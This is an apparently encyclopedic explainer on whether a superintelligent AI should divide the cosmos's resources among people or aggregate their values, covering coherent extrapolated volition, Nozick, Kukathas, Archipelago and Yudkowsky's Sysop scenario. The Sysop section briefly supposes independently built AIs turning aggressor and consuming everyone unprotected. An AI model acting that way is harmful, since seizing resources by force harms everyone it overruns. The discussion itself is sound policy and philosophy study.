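# Dividing resources among people as an alternative to aggregating their values

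## What does it mean to divide resources instead of combining values?

Dividing resources is one answer to what a very powerful AI should do for people who want different things. The more familiar answer is aggregation, in which the AI combines everyone's values or preferences into a single ranking or plan that governs everything. Under division, separate people or groups control separate resources and can use them according to their own values. The question comes up mostly in writing about superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human. Such a system might settle how to use the cosmic endowment, which is all the matter and energy, spanning many galaxies, that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use.

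A much smaller case shows most of the issues. Ana, Ben and Chandra have 120 units of land, all of the same quality, and nobody else has a claim to it. Ana wants wilderness, Ben wants a dense city, and Chandra wants a religious community that lives by its own law. A planner who aggregates their values looks for the best single plan for all 120 units, while one who divides the land gives each of them 40 units and lets them decide how to use it.

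### Preferences, utility and aggregation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines preferring one option to another as finding it more desirable or more worth choosing. Decision theorists usually assume that a person can compare any two options and that the comparisons do not run in a circle. If the list of options is finite, they can then write the person's ranking as a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred options.

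Suppose every plan under consideration devotes all 120 units to a single use. Ana ranks wilderness first, the city second and the religious community last. Any numbers in that order would fit her ranking, so we can't tell from it how much she prefers wilderness to the city. A standard way to find out is to offer her gambles. If her worst option is set at 0 and her best at 1, and she is indifferent between the city for certain and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of wilderness and a 1/4 chance of the religious community, the city gets 0.75. The table adds invented figures of the same sort for Ben and Chandra.

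| Plan for all 120 units | Ana | Ben | Chandra | Sum | Sum with Chandra's figures tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilderness | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| City | 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Religious community | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 | 3.25 |

An aggregation rule takes everyone's votes or preferences and returns one collective decision. Adding up utilities is such a rule, and here it picks the city. But people's choices among gambles don't determine the zero point or the unit of each person's scale. If *u* represents Chandra's preferences, so does *a·u + b* for any positive *a*. If her figures are tripled, the religious community wins, although nobody's preferences have changed. Chandra may experience her best and worst outcomes as bliss and torment, or she may find all three outcomes tolerable; her choices among gambles would be the same either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy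 concludes that utility functions permit no meaningful comparison between people without further assumptions. Anyone who adds them up has to assume something about how the scales compare, for instance that everybody's runs from 0 to 1.

Majority voting needs no exchange rate, but it fails in this case because every plan loses to some other plan by two votes to one. Ana and Chandra prefer wilderness to the city, Ana and Ben prefer the city to the religious community, and Ben and Chandra prefer the religious community to wilderness. Nicolas de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces the development from his work to Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet five plausible conditions at once. Few specialists now conclude that aggregation is hopeless, and many agree with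 the economist Amartya Sen that a planner may need more information than rankings contain, such as measures of welfare that can be compared between people.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known aggregating proposal for AI is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that an AI should act on what people would agree in wanting if they knew more and thought better. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in the relevant sense Fred wants box B. The AI would make far more ambitious inferences about everyone, including how people's views would develop through contact with one another. It would act where the results agree and hold back where they do not. Strength and clarity would matter as well as numbers, so a strong and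 clear preference among 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak and confused one among 60 per cent. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives an example in which nearly everyone would want protection from a machine that turns people into paperclips, but people would still disagree about pizza toppings, so the AI should leave the toppings alone.

An aggregating procedure can therefore leave people a great deal of freedom. It could even divide the land, if Ana, Ben and Chandra would all agree to that on reflection. Yudkowsky thought that humanity's combined volition should choose a few general rules and not "optimize every detail of individual lives". Aggregation and division differ in who has authority over each piece of land, and a central authority need not choose a uniform landscape.

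### The four parts of a division

A full description of a division must specify what the shares contain, who holds them, how large they are, and which rules bind all the holders.

A share is the portion of territory, matter, energy or computing power that one holder controls. In the blogger Scott Alexander's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), the shares are islands where like-minded people found colonies. Yudkowsky had described a more literal division in the glossary of *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), in which each inhabitant of the Solar System has a share of its resources and a superintelligence called a "Sysop" acts as an operating system for all its matter. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's *Personal Universes* (2019) proposes giving each person a simulated world that adjusts to their values.

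Simulated worlds still require people to divide physical resources, because the machines that run them use matter and energy. Yampolskiy lists the allocation of those resources among the problems still open. But simulation changes what a share can provide. With enough computing power, Ana's 40 units could run a wilderness that seems to her as large as a continent. Whether that would give her what she wanted depends on whether she wanted the experience of wilderness or actual forests with wolves in them.

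A holder is the person or community that controls a share. Yampolskiy's holders are individuals and Alexander's are communities, most of them with a founding charter. The choice matters for Chandra because a religious community needs more than one member. But if the community holds the 40 units, its members have no land of their own, and one of them may come to prefer Ben's city. *Stratified Utopia* (2025), an essay about the far future, divides the cosmos among value systems, and one person may have several. Everyday attachments get the region near Earth, and more abstract ideals, such as the greatest total wellbeing, get distant galaxies. A value system cannot manage a galaxy, so a person or community would have to hold its share.

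Deciding the size of shares looks simple in the example because there are three people and the land is uniform, but shares don't have to be equal. The scenario *AI 2040* ends with the distribution of wealth from before advanced AI carrying over into permanent property rights in space, and with some people buying other people's galaxies. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* (2026) objects that this would create a permanent underclass, though one that is rich by present standards.

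Even an "equal" division is ambiguous when the resources differ in kind. *Stratified Utopia* gives an example in which one party values nearby resources a hundred times as much as distant ones, and the other party has the opposite preference. If each takes half of everything, each scores 50.5 out of a possible 101. If each takes all of the kind it prefers, each scores 100. The essay quotes the philosopher William MacAskill, who imagines a similar bargain in which people with common-sense values keep the Milky Way and a smaller group of utilitarians gets every other reachable galaxy. That division is very unequal by volume, but both groups might be nearly satisfied.

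Background rules bind every holder, whatever the holders decide within their own shares. Alexander's communities may not make war on one another, must stop pollution that harms their neighbours, and must let members leave. Yudkowsky's Sysop would refuse a request to kill someone else, to take more than one's share, or to alter a person against that person's will. Such rules have moral content, and their wording can be hard to settle. A supplement to *AI 2040* on the government of space concedes that fixing the precise bounds of the common rules on torture and slavery might take considerable reflection by a superintelligence. The holders still need one answer for everybody on such points, although division removes that need elsewhere.

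Yudkowsky uses the phrase in a slightly different sense. His "universal background rules" are regularities that people would experience as laws of nature, much as they experience ageing now. Under a powerful enough AI the two senses are nearly the same, because a prohibition that nobody can break works in practice like a law of nature.

All this assumes that something enforces the shares. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* considers putting a guardian AI on each probe sent to another star, so that the colony it founds cannot seize resources belonging to others. Over interstellar distances, punishment would come too late. The essay *On Owning Galaxies* (2026) doubts that property rights would restrain a superintelligence, since it could surely find a legally binding way to get people to sign their property away. This is a good objection to relying on property rights to control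 an AI, but Yampolskiy does not rely on them for that. He starts from the assumption that researchers can build an AI that learns each person's values correctly and serves them, and his proposal to divide resources covers only how to use such an AI.

### One plan for 120 units, or 40 units each

A planner who aggregates values might turn all 120 units into a city, or might zone 40 for wilderness, 40 for the city and 40 for the religious community. Division would produce the same map as the second plan, but the two approaches would differ later, when somebody wanted a change.

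Suppose that after ten years Ana wants an orchard on five of her units. If she owns the land as her share, she can plant it. If the land is a zone in a common plan, the orchard requires a change to the plan, Ben's and Chandra's preferences count alongside hers, and she may not get it. Or suppose that ten more units of city and ten fewer of wilderness would raise total utility, given how the planner weighs one person's utility against another's. Under the common plan, the boundary should then move whether or not Ana agrees, whereas under division Ben would have to offer her something in exchange for the land.

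Division gives Ana control over a share of the land, but equal shares may do unequal amounts of good. Forty units may be too few for a wilderness with large predators, while a dense city might fit into ten. A planner who knew this could assign 80 units to Ana, 10 to Ben and 30 to Chandra, which might please Ana enormously and leave the others only slightly worse off. With fixed equal shares, the three can reach that result only if they can trade and Ana has something that Ben and Chandra want. This is an argument for aggregation, though it depends on the planner correctly judging how much each person gains and loses.

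### A final arrangement or a first instruction

Division can be the outcome an AI eventually brings about or the instruction its builders give it at the start. Conflating the two causes much confusion. Yudkowsky thought an AI that serves each person's volition separately would make sense as a final arrangement. He rejected it as a starting point because any mistake the builders made in the rules between individuals would be permanent.

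Two AIs could divide the 120 units of land equally among Ana, Ben and Chandra while following different instructions. The builders of the first tell it to find out what the inhabitants would agree to and then carry that out, so it consults or models the three and splits the land equally. The builders of the second simply tell it to give them 40 units each. If the three would have concluded, after more thought, that a fourth person had a fair claim to some of the land, only the first AI could take account of that.

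Yampolskiy's proposal is closer to the fixed instruction. He proposes personal universes to avoid merging values, which he considers the hardest part of aligning an AI with many people. Each universe would follow its occupant's own "Personal CEV", so he keeps the extrapolation from Yudkowsky's scheme but drops the step that combines the results.

Some writers consider how likely division is. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that different groups may end up with different parts of the future's resources, and uses this as a reason to doubt that the future must be either close to the best possible or close to worthless. *Stratified Utopia* gives the arrangement it describes a likelihood of about 5 per cent. Resources could be divided through bargaining, or through the ordinary growth of existing property, without anyone having adopted division as a principle. Evidence that division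 is likely would not show that it is fair.

### How division differs from redistributing income

Most proposals to share out the wealth that AI creates are something other than division, though they can sound like it. Phil Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, sort the main ones by how much control they give citizens over the machines and firms that produce the income. A universal basic income pays everyone cash, and citizens influence the firms only through their votes and the laws that follow. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns capital and distributes the dividends. Universal basic capital gives people assets of their own, which may carry a shareholder's vote. To give citizens the most control, Trammell and Ho imagine providing each one with valuable equipment and a device that lets the owner direct it, shut it down or even destroy it. Universal basic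 services, another variant, supply goods such as food and housing directly.

Any of these could make Ana, Ben and Chandra equally rich while keeping all 120 units under the same laws. If each received a third of the rent, for example, Ana could spend hers on visits to a national park, and Chandra could build a place of worship. But Chandra could not make her religion's day of rest binding on a district, and Ben could not abolish the building code. Division would give them these powers, within the background rules.

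The difference between owning resources and governing them is a matter of degree, because every division keeps some common law and ordinary ownership already includes some freedom from interference. A person who owned a whole galaxy, under a guardian AI that only prevented theft and aggression, would be much closer to a sovereign than to a shareholder. If the background rules instead limited how high Ben could build and set what Chandra's schools must teach, each would own their 40 units only as ordinary property.

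## Which theories of separate communities came first?

The argument that people who want different things should live under different rules is older than the writing on superintelligence. The philosopher Robert Nozick gave it its best-known modern form in 1974. The political theorist Chandran Kukathas published a rival version in 2003, and the bloggers Mencius Moldbug and Scott Alexander later added their own. All four versions let people choose among communities. They differ mostly on who, if anyone, should have authority over the communities and how that authority should be used.

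### Nozick's imagined worlds

Most of Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) defends the minimal state, which protects people against violence, theft and fraud, enforces contracts and does little else. In the last chapter, Nozick asks whether anyone could find such a state inspiring. He takes utopia to mean the best possible world, but the best world for one person will not be the best for another. So he looks for a sense in which a world could be the best for each person who lives in it.

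In Nozick's thought experiment, you imagine a world, and it comes into existence with you and everyone else you imagined living in it. Every rational inhabitant may stay or imagine another world and move there, and the people they imagine may leave in turn. Leaving takes no effort or resources, and, as Thousand Nations' *Robert Nozick's Framework for Utopia* (2009) points out, neither does creating a world. Nozick calls a world that everyone may leave in this way an association, and one that some inhabitants may not leave an "east-berlin".

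An association is stable if no member can imagine another that they would rather join and that they believe would also be stable. The second condition excludes alternatives that wouldn't last. For example, Ben might prefer a city where everyone else works for him without pay, but he knows the others would leave, so imagining that city gives him no reason to move.

The same reasoning rules out exploitation by groups. Suppose ten people in a world of a hundred live off the other ninety. The ninety would be better off in a copy of the world without the ten, so they would move there together. In general, an association is stable only if it contains no smaller group whose members would all do better on their own. Game theorists use a related condition to define the core of a game, which is the set of outcomes in which no group of players could make all its members better off by breaking away.

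### Why members receive what they contribute

Nozick next asks on what terms an association would take in a new member. Let *U* stand for the utility of an association that acts as a single agent. It will admit Chandra only if

*U*(admitting Chandra) ≥ *U*(excluding Chandra).

Suppose a village would gain 12 units from Chandra's presence. Its members will not give up more than 12 units to get her. If they offer 8, another village that would also gain 12 can offer 10 and still come out ahead, and a third can offer 11. Chandra can imagine as many villages as she likes, so they cannot collude to keep the offers low, and the bidding rises towards 12. This is her marginal contribution, the difference her presence makes to the others. Firms that compete for a worker bid up the wage in the same way. Nozick concludes that each member of a stable association receives their marginal contribution.

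He then qualifies the result. Members may give part of their income away. A community may also adopt another rule, such as equal shares, but only unanimously, because any dissenter would move to a world of people who agreed with them. The 12 units also measure only what the villagers give up. Chandra may value living among people of her own religion far more than that, and they give up nothing by being her neighbours. For this reason Nozick doesn't expect anyone to choose a world of dependent inferiors. Such a world would offer its creator a great deal, but the creator would enjoy living there less than among equals with different talents.

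The argument is informal, and Nozick admits he has not shown that any stable association exists. For example, if a community of *n* members produced *n*² units of utility and divided them equally, ten members would get 10 units each and twenty would get 20 each, so everybody would keep leaving for a larger community. Nozick also has to forbid people to imagine inhabitants designed to want nothing better than the world they are in. This restriction becomes important when a holder can create minds.

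Payment by contribution differs greatly from giving Ana, Ben and Chandra 40 units each. Worlds are free in Nozick's model, so nobody competes for land, but people do compete for one another's company. A person whom no association valued would receive nothing except through gifts or an agreed rule of sharing. The model therefore helps little with dividing a fixed stock of resources, where people's claims conflict even if they never want to meet.

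### From the model to a society of communities

Nozick calls the model's real-world counterpart the framework, a society with a wide range of communities. People may join a community if its members accept them, and may leave or reshape it. He wants the framework mainly because people differ. He lists several dozen people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Picasso and the Buddha, and invites the reader to describe one society that would be best for them all, including whether it would have private property and whether parents would raise their own children. Even people who share values give them different weights, and no society can realise every good at once. A range of communities would let more people come close to the life they want than a single kind could.

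Nozick also argues that even if one kind of society is best for everybody, nobody knows enough to design it in advance, because people and their relationships are too complicated. He thinks it is better to let groups try many patterns and let people abandon or modify those they dislike. He calls this a filter device, in contrast to a design device, which produces one plan. Better communities should in turn suggest better ideas for new ones. The process also has an advantage over biological evolution, since people can remember a pattern they once rejected and try it again when conditions change.

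The framework is libertarian, but the communities inside it need not be. A commune may require equal sharing and refuse to let members opt out and stay, although Nozick denies that a nation may do this. His reason is that members of a small community have to face nonconformists every day, while citizens of a nation only know that they exist. A small community may also own its land jointly. He leaves intermediate cases open, such as a village whose majority wants to ban offensive behaviour on the public streets.

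He is just as open about the differences between the model and reality:

- People cannot create the companions they want, so a community may never find enough members.
- Communities impinge on one another, which leads to disputes and makes defence necessary. In the model, one association affects another only by drawing away its members.
- It costs something to find out what other communities are like, and to move to them.
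- Some communities may keep their members ignorant of the alternatives so that they don't leave.

The number of communities will also be limited, and many people will find none that matches their values exactly. Nozick warns that when a society can't meet some of the ideal conditions, following the rest of the model as closely as possible may be worse than departing from it widely. He thinks his arguments support the framework but do not prove that it is right.

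Because of these differences, a real framework needs a central authority, which Nozick identifies with the minimal state. It would stop communities from seizing one another's people or assets, resolve conflicts they cannot settle peacefully themselves, and enforce each person's right to leave. He does not decide what people may take with them when they leave, or what they owe a community that paid for their education. He also offers little on how to control an authority strong enough for these tasks, and refers readers to the existing literature on federations and checks and balances.

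### Kukathas and toleration without agreement on justice

*The liberal archipelago* (Kukathas, 2003) starts from societies that already contain groups with different cultures and loyalties, and makes freedom of association the fundamental principle of a free society. *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (Norton, 2003) contrasts this with the usual position among left-liberals, who support special rights to protect minority cultures but expect minorities to respect their own members' liberal rights. Kukathas rejects both the special rights and the expectation. Under this theory, Chandra's religious community could claim no special rights for its culture, but it could govern its members by rules that Ana and Ben think unjust, and members who objected could leave.

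Many liberal theorists, especially those influenced by John Rawls, look for principles of justice that citizens with different beliefs could all accept. Kukathas doubts that a free society needs such agreement, since people disagree about justice as well as religion. He also objects to treating toleration as a way of promoting personal autonomy, because a government that requires people to become independent-minded does not tolerate those who believe they ought to obey a tradition. He wants to protect liberty of conscience, including the liberty to live with others under rules that leave little room for individual choice.

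Both Nozick and Kukathas permit illiberal communities, but they arrange authority differently. Nozick places one state above many communities. For most of his book he justifies that state by a theory of individual rights, though he intends the last chapter to stand without that theory. Kukathas describes competing and overlapping jurisdictions rather than a hierarchy. He considers an archipelago a better metaphor for a free society than the old metaphors of a body politic or a ship of state, which suggest a single head or captain. Mises Review's *The Inviolable Conscience* (2005) notes that Kukathas sympathizes with some forms of anarchism but does not rule out every role for the state.

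Overlapping jurisdictions are hard to fit into a division of the cosmos. A person can belong to a church, a profession and a town at once, and each decides different matters. If every galaxy is assigned to one holder, authority is based on territory, and it isn't obvious how to accommodate loyalties that cross the boundaries.

### Patchwork and Alexander's Archipelago

Curtis Yarvin, a software developer writing under the pen name Moldbug, described Patchwork in 2008. He imagined replacing existing countries with many small sovereign territories, each run for profit by a joint-stock company. Residents would have no vote but could leave, so the companies would have to treat them well enough to keep them. Nozick's framework would permit such territories, but also democracies and communes.

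Alexander says in one version of *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* that he came up with the same utopia as Nozick and Moldbug without knowing of either. He did so while trying to rescue an online game in which the players invented countries. Some players wanted wizards, some steel quotas and some starships, and nobody could explain why the countries with starships had not conquered the ones with knights. In 2011 he started a parallel game with a world government that kept each country at its chosen level of technology and magic and protected it from the others. About two dozen people took part, and the game began to fade after about a year.

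The political argument in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* starts from the liberal principle that people may do as they like unless they harm others. If harm covers only violence and theft, the principle misses indirect effects, such as the extra smoking caused by tobacco advertisements. But if it covers those effects too, every faction can describe its opponents' way of life as harmful, and the disputes never end. Separate communities would let people live without tobacco advertisements before anyone settles whether the advertisements count as harm.

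A wizard supplies the empty islands and helps set up a united government, UniGov. Its tasks overlap with those of Nozick's central authority but go further.

| Matter | Nozick's central authority | Alexander's UniGov |
|---|---|---|
| War | Stops communities from invading one another | Does the same, with a military that every community helps to fund |
| Pollution and other disputes | Settles conflicts that communities cannot settle peacefully | Stops carbon emissions that threaten other communities, by force if necessary |
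| Unwanted media and technology | No stated task | Stops outsiders from imposing them on a community |
| Leaving | Enforces the right to leave | Runs embassies, gives free transport and punishes any community that coerces people to stay |
| Children | Must somehow ensure that they learn of alternatives | Enforces strict laws on child-rearing and teaches every child a compulsory class about other communities |
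| New communities | Lets anyone start one | Provides a ship to any group with enough support |
| People who fit nowhere | No stated task | Governs a neutral capital that admits everyone |
| Taxes between communities | May not force one community to subsidise another | May tax people who enjoy a community's expensive schools and then move away to avoid paying for them |

Alexander compares UniGov to a night-watchman state and says it does very little apart from its work on children and taxes, but the work on children is a large exception. Each community decides how much contact it has with outside ideas, yet it must admit a UniGov teacher who gives its children a basic view of the world free of brainwashing. Somebody in UniGov must decide what that view contains. A community that regards the outside world as a temptation to sin will hardly consider the class neutral, so the disagreement about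 values that separation was supposed to settle continues as a disagreement about what to teach.

### Does separation follow from the fact that people differ?

The philosopher Ralf Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, examines how much of Nozick's conclusion holds in the real world. If people stay in a community when leaving is free, they know of nothing better, but if leaving is costly, they may stay because they cannot afford to go or because each is waiting for the others to move first. Bader concludes that stability is evidence of a good community only where nobody is coerced and moving costs nothing. A state that did more than Nozick's, for instance by reducing the cost of moving, might bring people closer to the communities they want. UniGov's free transport is a policy of this kind, although Alexander doubts that many people would use it.

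The framework's prohibitions also have gaps. The stability test applies only to the people now alive and their current preferences, so a community could pass it by killing or brainwashing its dissatisfied members. Nozick's theory of rights would condemn the killings, but he wanted the argument of his last chapter to work without that theory. Bader finds a similar gap over property. The central authority must stop communities from seizing one another's assets, but the argument from human differences doesn't determine who owns those assets. Deciding who owns what is most of the problem in dividing galaxies, which nobody owns, though it may seem a minor issue for land that already has owners.

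Bader's discussion of second-best cases is even more relevant to the choice between division and aggregation. Suppose that Chandra's community will collapse unless its only doctor stays, and the doctor would rather live in Ben's city. Forcing the doctor to stay would leave one person in the wrong community, but letting the doctor go would leave everyone else without the community they want. When not everyone's preferences can be satisfied, an authority that wants to get as close as possible to utopia has to weigh some people's preferences against others', which is aggregation. A defender of division can answer that the doctor may leave even if forcing the doctor to stay would satisfy preferences better overall. I think a defender should give that answer, but it relies on a right to leave, which the observation that people differ does not establish.

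Bader also defends Nozick against critics who say he needs a hidden moral premise to exclude "imperialists", who want to force everyone into one kind of community. Bader replies that imperialists can found a community on their own principles, and that the framework only stops them from imposing it on others. If utopia has to be best for each person, it can satisfy only preferences that can all be satisfied together, and the largest such set consists of people's preferences about their own communities. Bader accepts that any state doing more than the minimal one would rule out some people's ideal community. But this sets only an upper limit on what the state should do, and people might still do better with less than a minimal state, or with none.

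Kukathas (2012), in *E pluribus plurum*, argues for having no state. According to Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, his case is that even a minimal state has to collect taxes, which could ruin communities that produce little surplus, and decide how easy leaving should be. It would also develop interests of its own and would "never be merely a framework". The blog replies that Nozick was defending an ideal state, one that could arise from anarchy without violating anybody's rights, so the record of actual states does not refute him. It adds that actual anarchies have been violent. The reply may rescue Nozick's theory of legitimacy, but it does not address the practical worry. Anyone who sets up a real authority to guard the boundaries needs to know how it will behave, and showing that it could have arisen without violating rights does little to predict that.

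*Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star Codex*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the wizard in Archipelago removes every difficulty that makes politics hard, so nothing follows for our own world. Commenters replied that Alexander offers a model rather than a plan, and that a model can leave out a great deal and still help people judge a direction, such as whether it would be good for California or Texas to secede. The critic answered that compulsory training for every dog would make sense in a world where dogs stood seven feet tall, but that this is no reason to require it in ours.

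Part of this objection is weaker for the far future. Alexander concedes that we lack Archipelago's great advantage, "a vast frontier of unsettled land", but a civilisation able to reach other galaxies would have one. The critic also predicts that people would leave whenever their community's rules went against them, until most communities had one or two members. But the need to be self-sufficient would keep communities large, and people would put up with oppression to get the goods their community produced. If machines did all the work, people would have less need of a large community but would still want to leave when its rules went against them. Communities might then break up into something like Yampolskiy's personal universes, with one occupant each.

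More frontier would not answer the critic's questions about who serves in UniGov's military, who chooses its teachers, and what checks limit its power. Alexander imagines that the inhabitants are proud to pay its taxes, but he does not say that they have a vote in how it governs. The commenters who defended the essay as a model did not address this problem, which Nozick had also set aside forty years earlier.

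### Links to the writing on AI

Yudkowsky described the Sysop in 2001, before Moldbug and Alexander wrote about separate communities and before Kukathas's book appeared, so those works could not have influenced it. Kukathas had been developing his arguments for years by then, however, so the dates do not rule out his influence. Yampolskiy started from Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition. Similarity to Nozick is weak evidence of borrowing, since Alexander arrived at much the same arrangement while trying to keep starships and knights in one game.

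## How did early writers on superintelligence propose to give people shares?

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky wanted an AI that would carry out people's wishes without letting them harm one another, and he relied partly on ownership to decide which wishes were harmful. The glossary describes a Friendly AI as one that does what people ask, as long as the request hurts nobody else or affects only their own matter, space or property. The AI would therefore cut down Ana's forest if she asked, but not if Ben did. Applying this definition requires a way to determine who owns what, which Yudkowsky provides in his Sysop Scenario, named after the system operators who ran shared computers.

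### The Sysop Scenario

In the scenario, a Friendly AI becomes superintelligent and develops nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom. It becomes the Sysop or builds one, and the Sysop spreads microscopic machines across the Earth. Everyone alive can then upload, which means continuing their mind on a computer, and receive a six-billionth of the Solar System, since the world had about six billion people in 2001. Or they can stay on Earth, permanently or while they decide.

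A six-billionth of the Solar System has about a third of the mass of Ceres, the largest asteroid, although nearly all of that mass would have to come from the Sun. Existing wealth would make no difference, because an AI with such technology would have no use for money. Yudkowsky thinks it would be fair to leave the Earth to the people who stay, if their share of humanity is at least as large as the Earth's share of the Solar System's mass. The Earth's share is about three millionths, so 18,000 people would be enough.

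Yudkowsky arrived at his reasons for putting one Sysop over all the shares by thinking about Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* (1998), in which uploaded people live peacefully in independent societies called polises. He supposes that each polis grew from a separate AI, whose founders chose their own definition of Friendliness. Most would be harmless, but he compares the process to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears. If each new AI had a 1 per cent chance of being an aggressor, the chance of at least one aggressor among 500 would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. An aggressor would consume everyone not already protected by another superintelligence.

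Perfect defences would prevent this, but they would also protect what Yudkowsky calls a hell polis, where a ruling class creates and tortures trillions of victims and no outsider can break in. The Sysop avoids both problems because it runs underneath every community. Communities could have their own virtual operating systems, but the Sysop would still block any attempt to create and abuse a conscious being. Even on Earth, it would stop people from using a home computer to create an AI that could suffer torment. Yudkowsky expects people to notice it very little. Someone who disliked interference could do anything else with their own mass, but if they tried to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house, the command would not work.

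Yudkowsky offers the scenario as a prediction. The builders would not program the AI to become a Sysop, and it would become one only if it concluded that this was the best way to be Friendly. Jim Fehlinger, a member of the Extropians mailing list for people who hoped to transform human life through technology, worried that a Sysop might go wrong over an eternity and asked whether people could take their own computing hardware and leave. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty*, replied that if the scenario failed badly enough, the AI would abandon it and people could leave without a Sysop. He did not say whether they could leave while it was still working. Anyone who left a working Sysop would be free to found a hell polis, so his argument for having a Sysop is also an argument against letting people leave it.

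### Dividing space only once

Uploaded people could copy themselves very quickly, which would undermine an equal division if the AI kept repeating it. Suppose Ana makes nine copies of herself and the AI divides the 120 units again among everyone alive. Each of the twelve holders now gets 10 units, so Ana and her copies have 100 in total. Ben and Chandra have each lost three-quarters of their land and have a reason to copy themselves too. Yudkowsky imagines humanity "cloning itself into abject poverty" three subjective seconds after superintelligence arrives.

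He suggests dividing the available mass once, among the people alive at the time, and keeping track of property from then on. Anyone who created a new citizen would have to give them at least a Minimum Living Space, perhaps enough computing power to think at full speed and form new memories until the end of the universe. If the minimum were 8 units, Ana could make four copies of herself, give each 8 of her 40 units, and keep 8. Ben and Chandra would still have 40 each.

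Yudkowsky traces the problem to *Engines of Creation*, the 1986 book by the engineer K. Eric Drexler that popularised nanotechnology. *Re: Land rights* (Hal Finney, 2001) shared with the Extropians mailing list the note in which Drexler compares three ways of distributing space. If people could claim whatever they put to use, somebody might release a self-copying machine and claim every unowned object within reach. If governments kept redistributing everything equally, the fastest-growing groups would reduce everyone else to bare subsistence, even if 99 per cent of people limited their births. In a world of six billion, the other 1 per cent would outnumber that majority after doubling seven times.

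Drexler therefore preferred a single division that gave everyone an equal, permanent share they could sell. He left lawyers to define "equal division". People would provide for their descendants out of their own shares, and automated defences called active shields would protect everyone from theft and aggression. He proposed 12 April 2011, fifty years after Yuri Gagarin's flight, as Inheritance Day. If somebody found a way to raise human reproduction tenfold before then, the date would move back to the previous 12 April so that people could not produce extra heirs in time for the division.

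Finney doubted that the owners could enforce their claims. He cited the economist Ronald Coase's theorem, which implies that resources will end up in efficient use whoever owns them first, provided that people can bargain easily. By that reasoning, the Pope might as well divide everything up. But a homesteader living on an asteroid can defend it, while an owner on Earth may find that somebody else has fortified it and the deed is worthless. A Sysop would solve this problem, if a civilisation had the resources to run one.

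### How much would a Sysop cost to run?

Anders Sandberg (2001), in *Re: Sysops and enlightened despots*, compared the Sysop to a well-meaning dictator who can never learn enough about what everybody wants. He argued that it would have to handle about as much information as the rest of society put together, and grow whenever society became more complex. Brian Atkins (2001) of the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, replied that the Sysop would only need to be as intelligent as the most complex being it met. After examining something once, it could store and reuse the result. He expected the cost to stay fairly steady, like that of electricity or government today.

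In May 2002 Wei Dai suggested that the list discuss how a Sysop should allocate resources among its "users". Eugen Leitl (2002), in *Re: Post Singularity Earth*, answered that Dai should first estimate what the Sysop itself would need, and the discussion turned from allocation to that question. Yudkowsky demanded figures, and Leitl estimated that the Sysop would need about 90 per cent of all available resources.

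Leitl assumed a civilisation that already used every atom and every joule, so whatever the Sysop consumed would come out of somebody's share. Each citizen would probably need a separate warden, because wardens would have to react immediately and signals take minutes or hours to cross the Solar System. A warden would have to be cleverer than the cleverest citizen, or somebody would outwit it. Since an action may cause harm only years later, the warden would have to model the surrounding world and work out the action's consequences before allowing it. Leitl thought the Sysop might also change what people wanted to do, which would take even more computing.

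If it takes *k* units of computing to watch one unit of the citizens' computing, the Sysop uses *k*/(*k* + 1) of the total. Sandberg's argument suggests a *k* of about 1, so the Sysop would use about half. Leitl's estimate requires a *k* of 9, and Atkins's comparison with electricity implies one well below 1. Leitl called his figure an off-the-cuff estimate, and his argument gives no particular reason for a *k* of 9.

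Yudkowsky replied that most of this prediction was unnecessary. The Sysop would carry out people's requests unless they interfered with somebody else's property, which should be easy to detect. If an action was so subtle that the Sysop couldn't tell whether it would help or hurt the person who asked for it, that person would have to take the risk. He called changing people's desires "pure evil" and said it was no part of his proposal.

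His reply also answers much of another objection from Sandberg, that no finite computation can identify every threat in advance. Atkins had argued that the Sysop could simulate anything it found that was no bigger than itself. This isn't enough, because a program could behave well for a million years and then attack, which a shorter simulation would miss. But a Sysop that controlled the hardware would not need to foresee the attack, because it could refuse the hostile command when it came. Refusing commands works better against a single identifiable act, such as firing a laser, than against damage that builds up from many small acts that each look harmless.

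Yudkowsky also argued that losing even 90 per cent of resources to the Sysop would hardly matter. Citizens might have 10⁵¹ bytes of computer memory instead of 10⁵², which he thought would feel more like a loss of 2 per cent, about the amount by which the exponent falls. This way of counting may suit someone who already has far more than they can use, but someone who wants to create as many happy lives as possible could create only a tenth as many. His better argument was that people without a Sysop would have to grab resources as fast as they could and use much of what they had for defence. The resources lost to the Sysop should be compared with those lost to that arms race, but nobody in the exchange estimated how much the arms race would consume.

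In *Re: fluffy funny or hungry beaver?*, an exchange from the following month, a critic also called absolute enforcement intrinsically evil, whatever the rules and whoever enforced them. Someone replied by asking whether the laws of physics are intrinsically evil. The comparison fits the experience of living under a Sysop, since both make some actions impossible. But nobody chose the laws of physics, while people living under a Sysop could reasonably ask why it enforces these rules and not others.

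### Domain protection

Russell Wallace later proposed domain protection, a rival to Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition. In *Re: Extrapolated volition*, Michael Wilson (2005) grouped it with plans that fix rules for the rest of history. He thought such plans were generally a bad idea because nobody can think the rules through well enough. Wallace wondered whether the two proposals were as different as they looked. He would have had far fewer problems with extrapolated volition if it included an escape clause letting people who disliked the path others were following take a different one.

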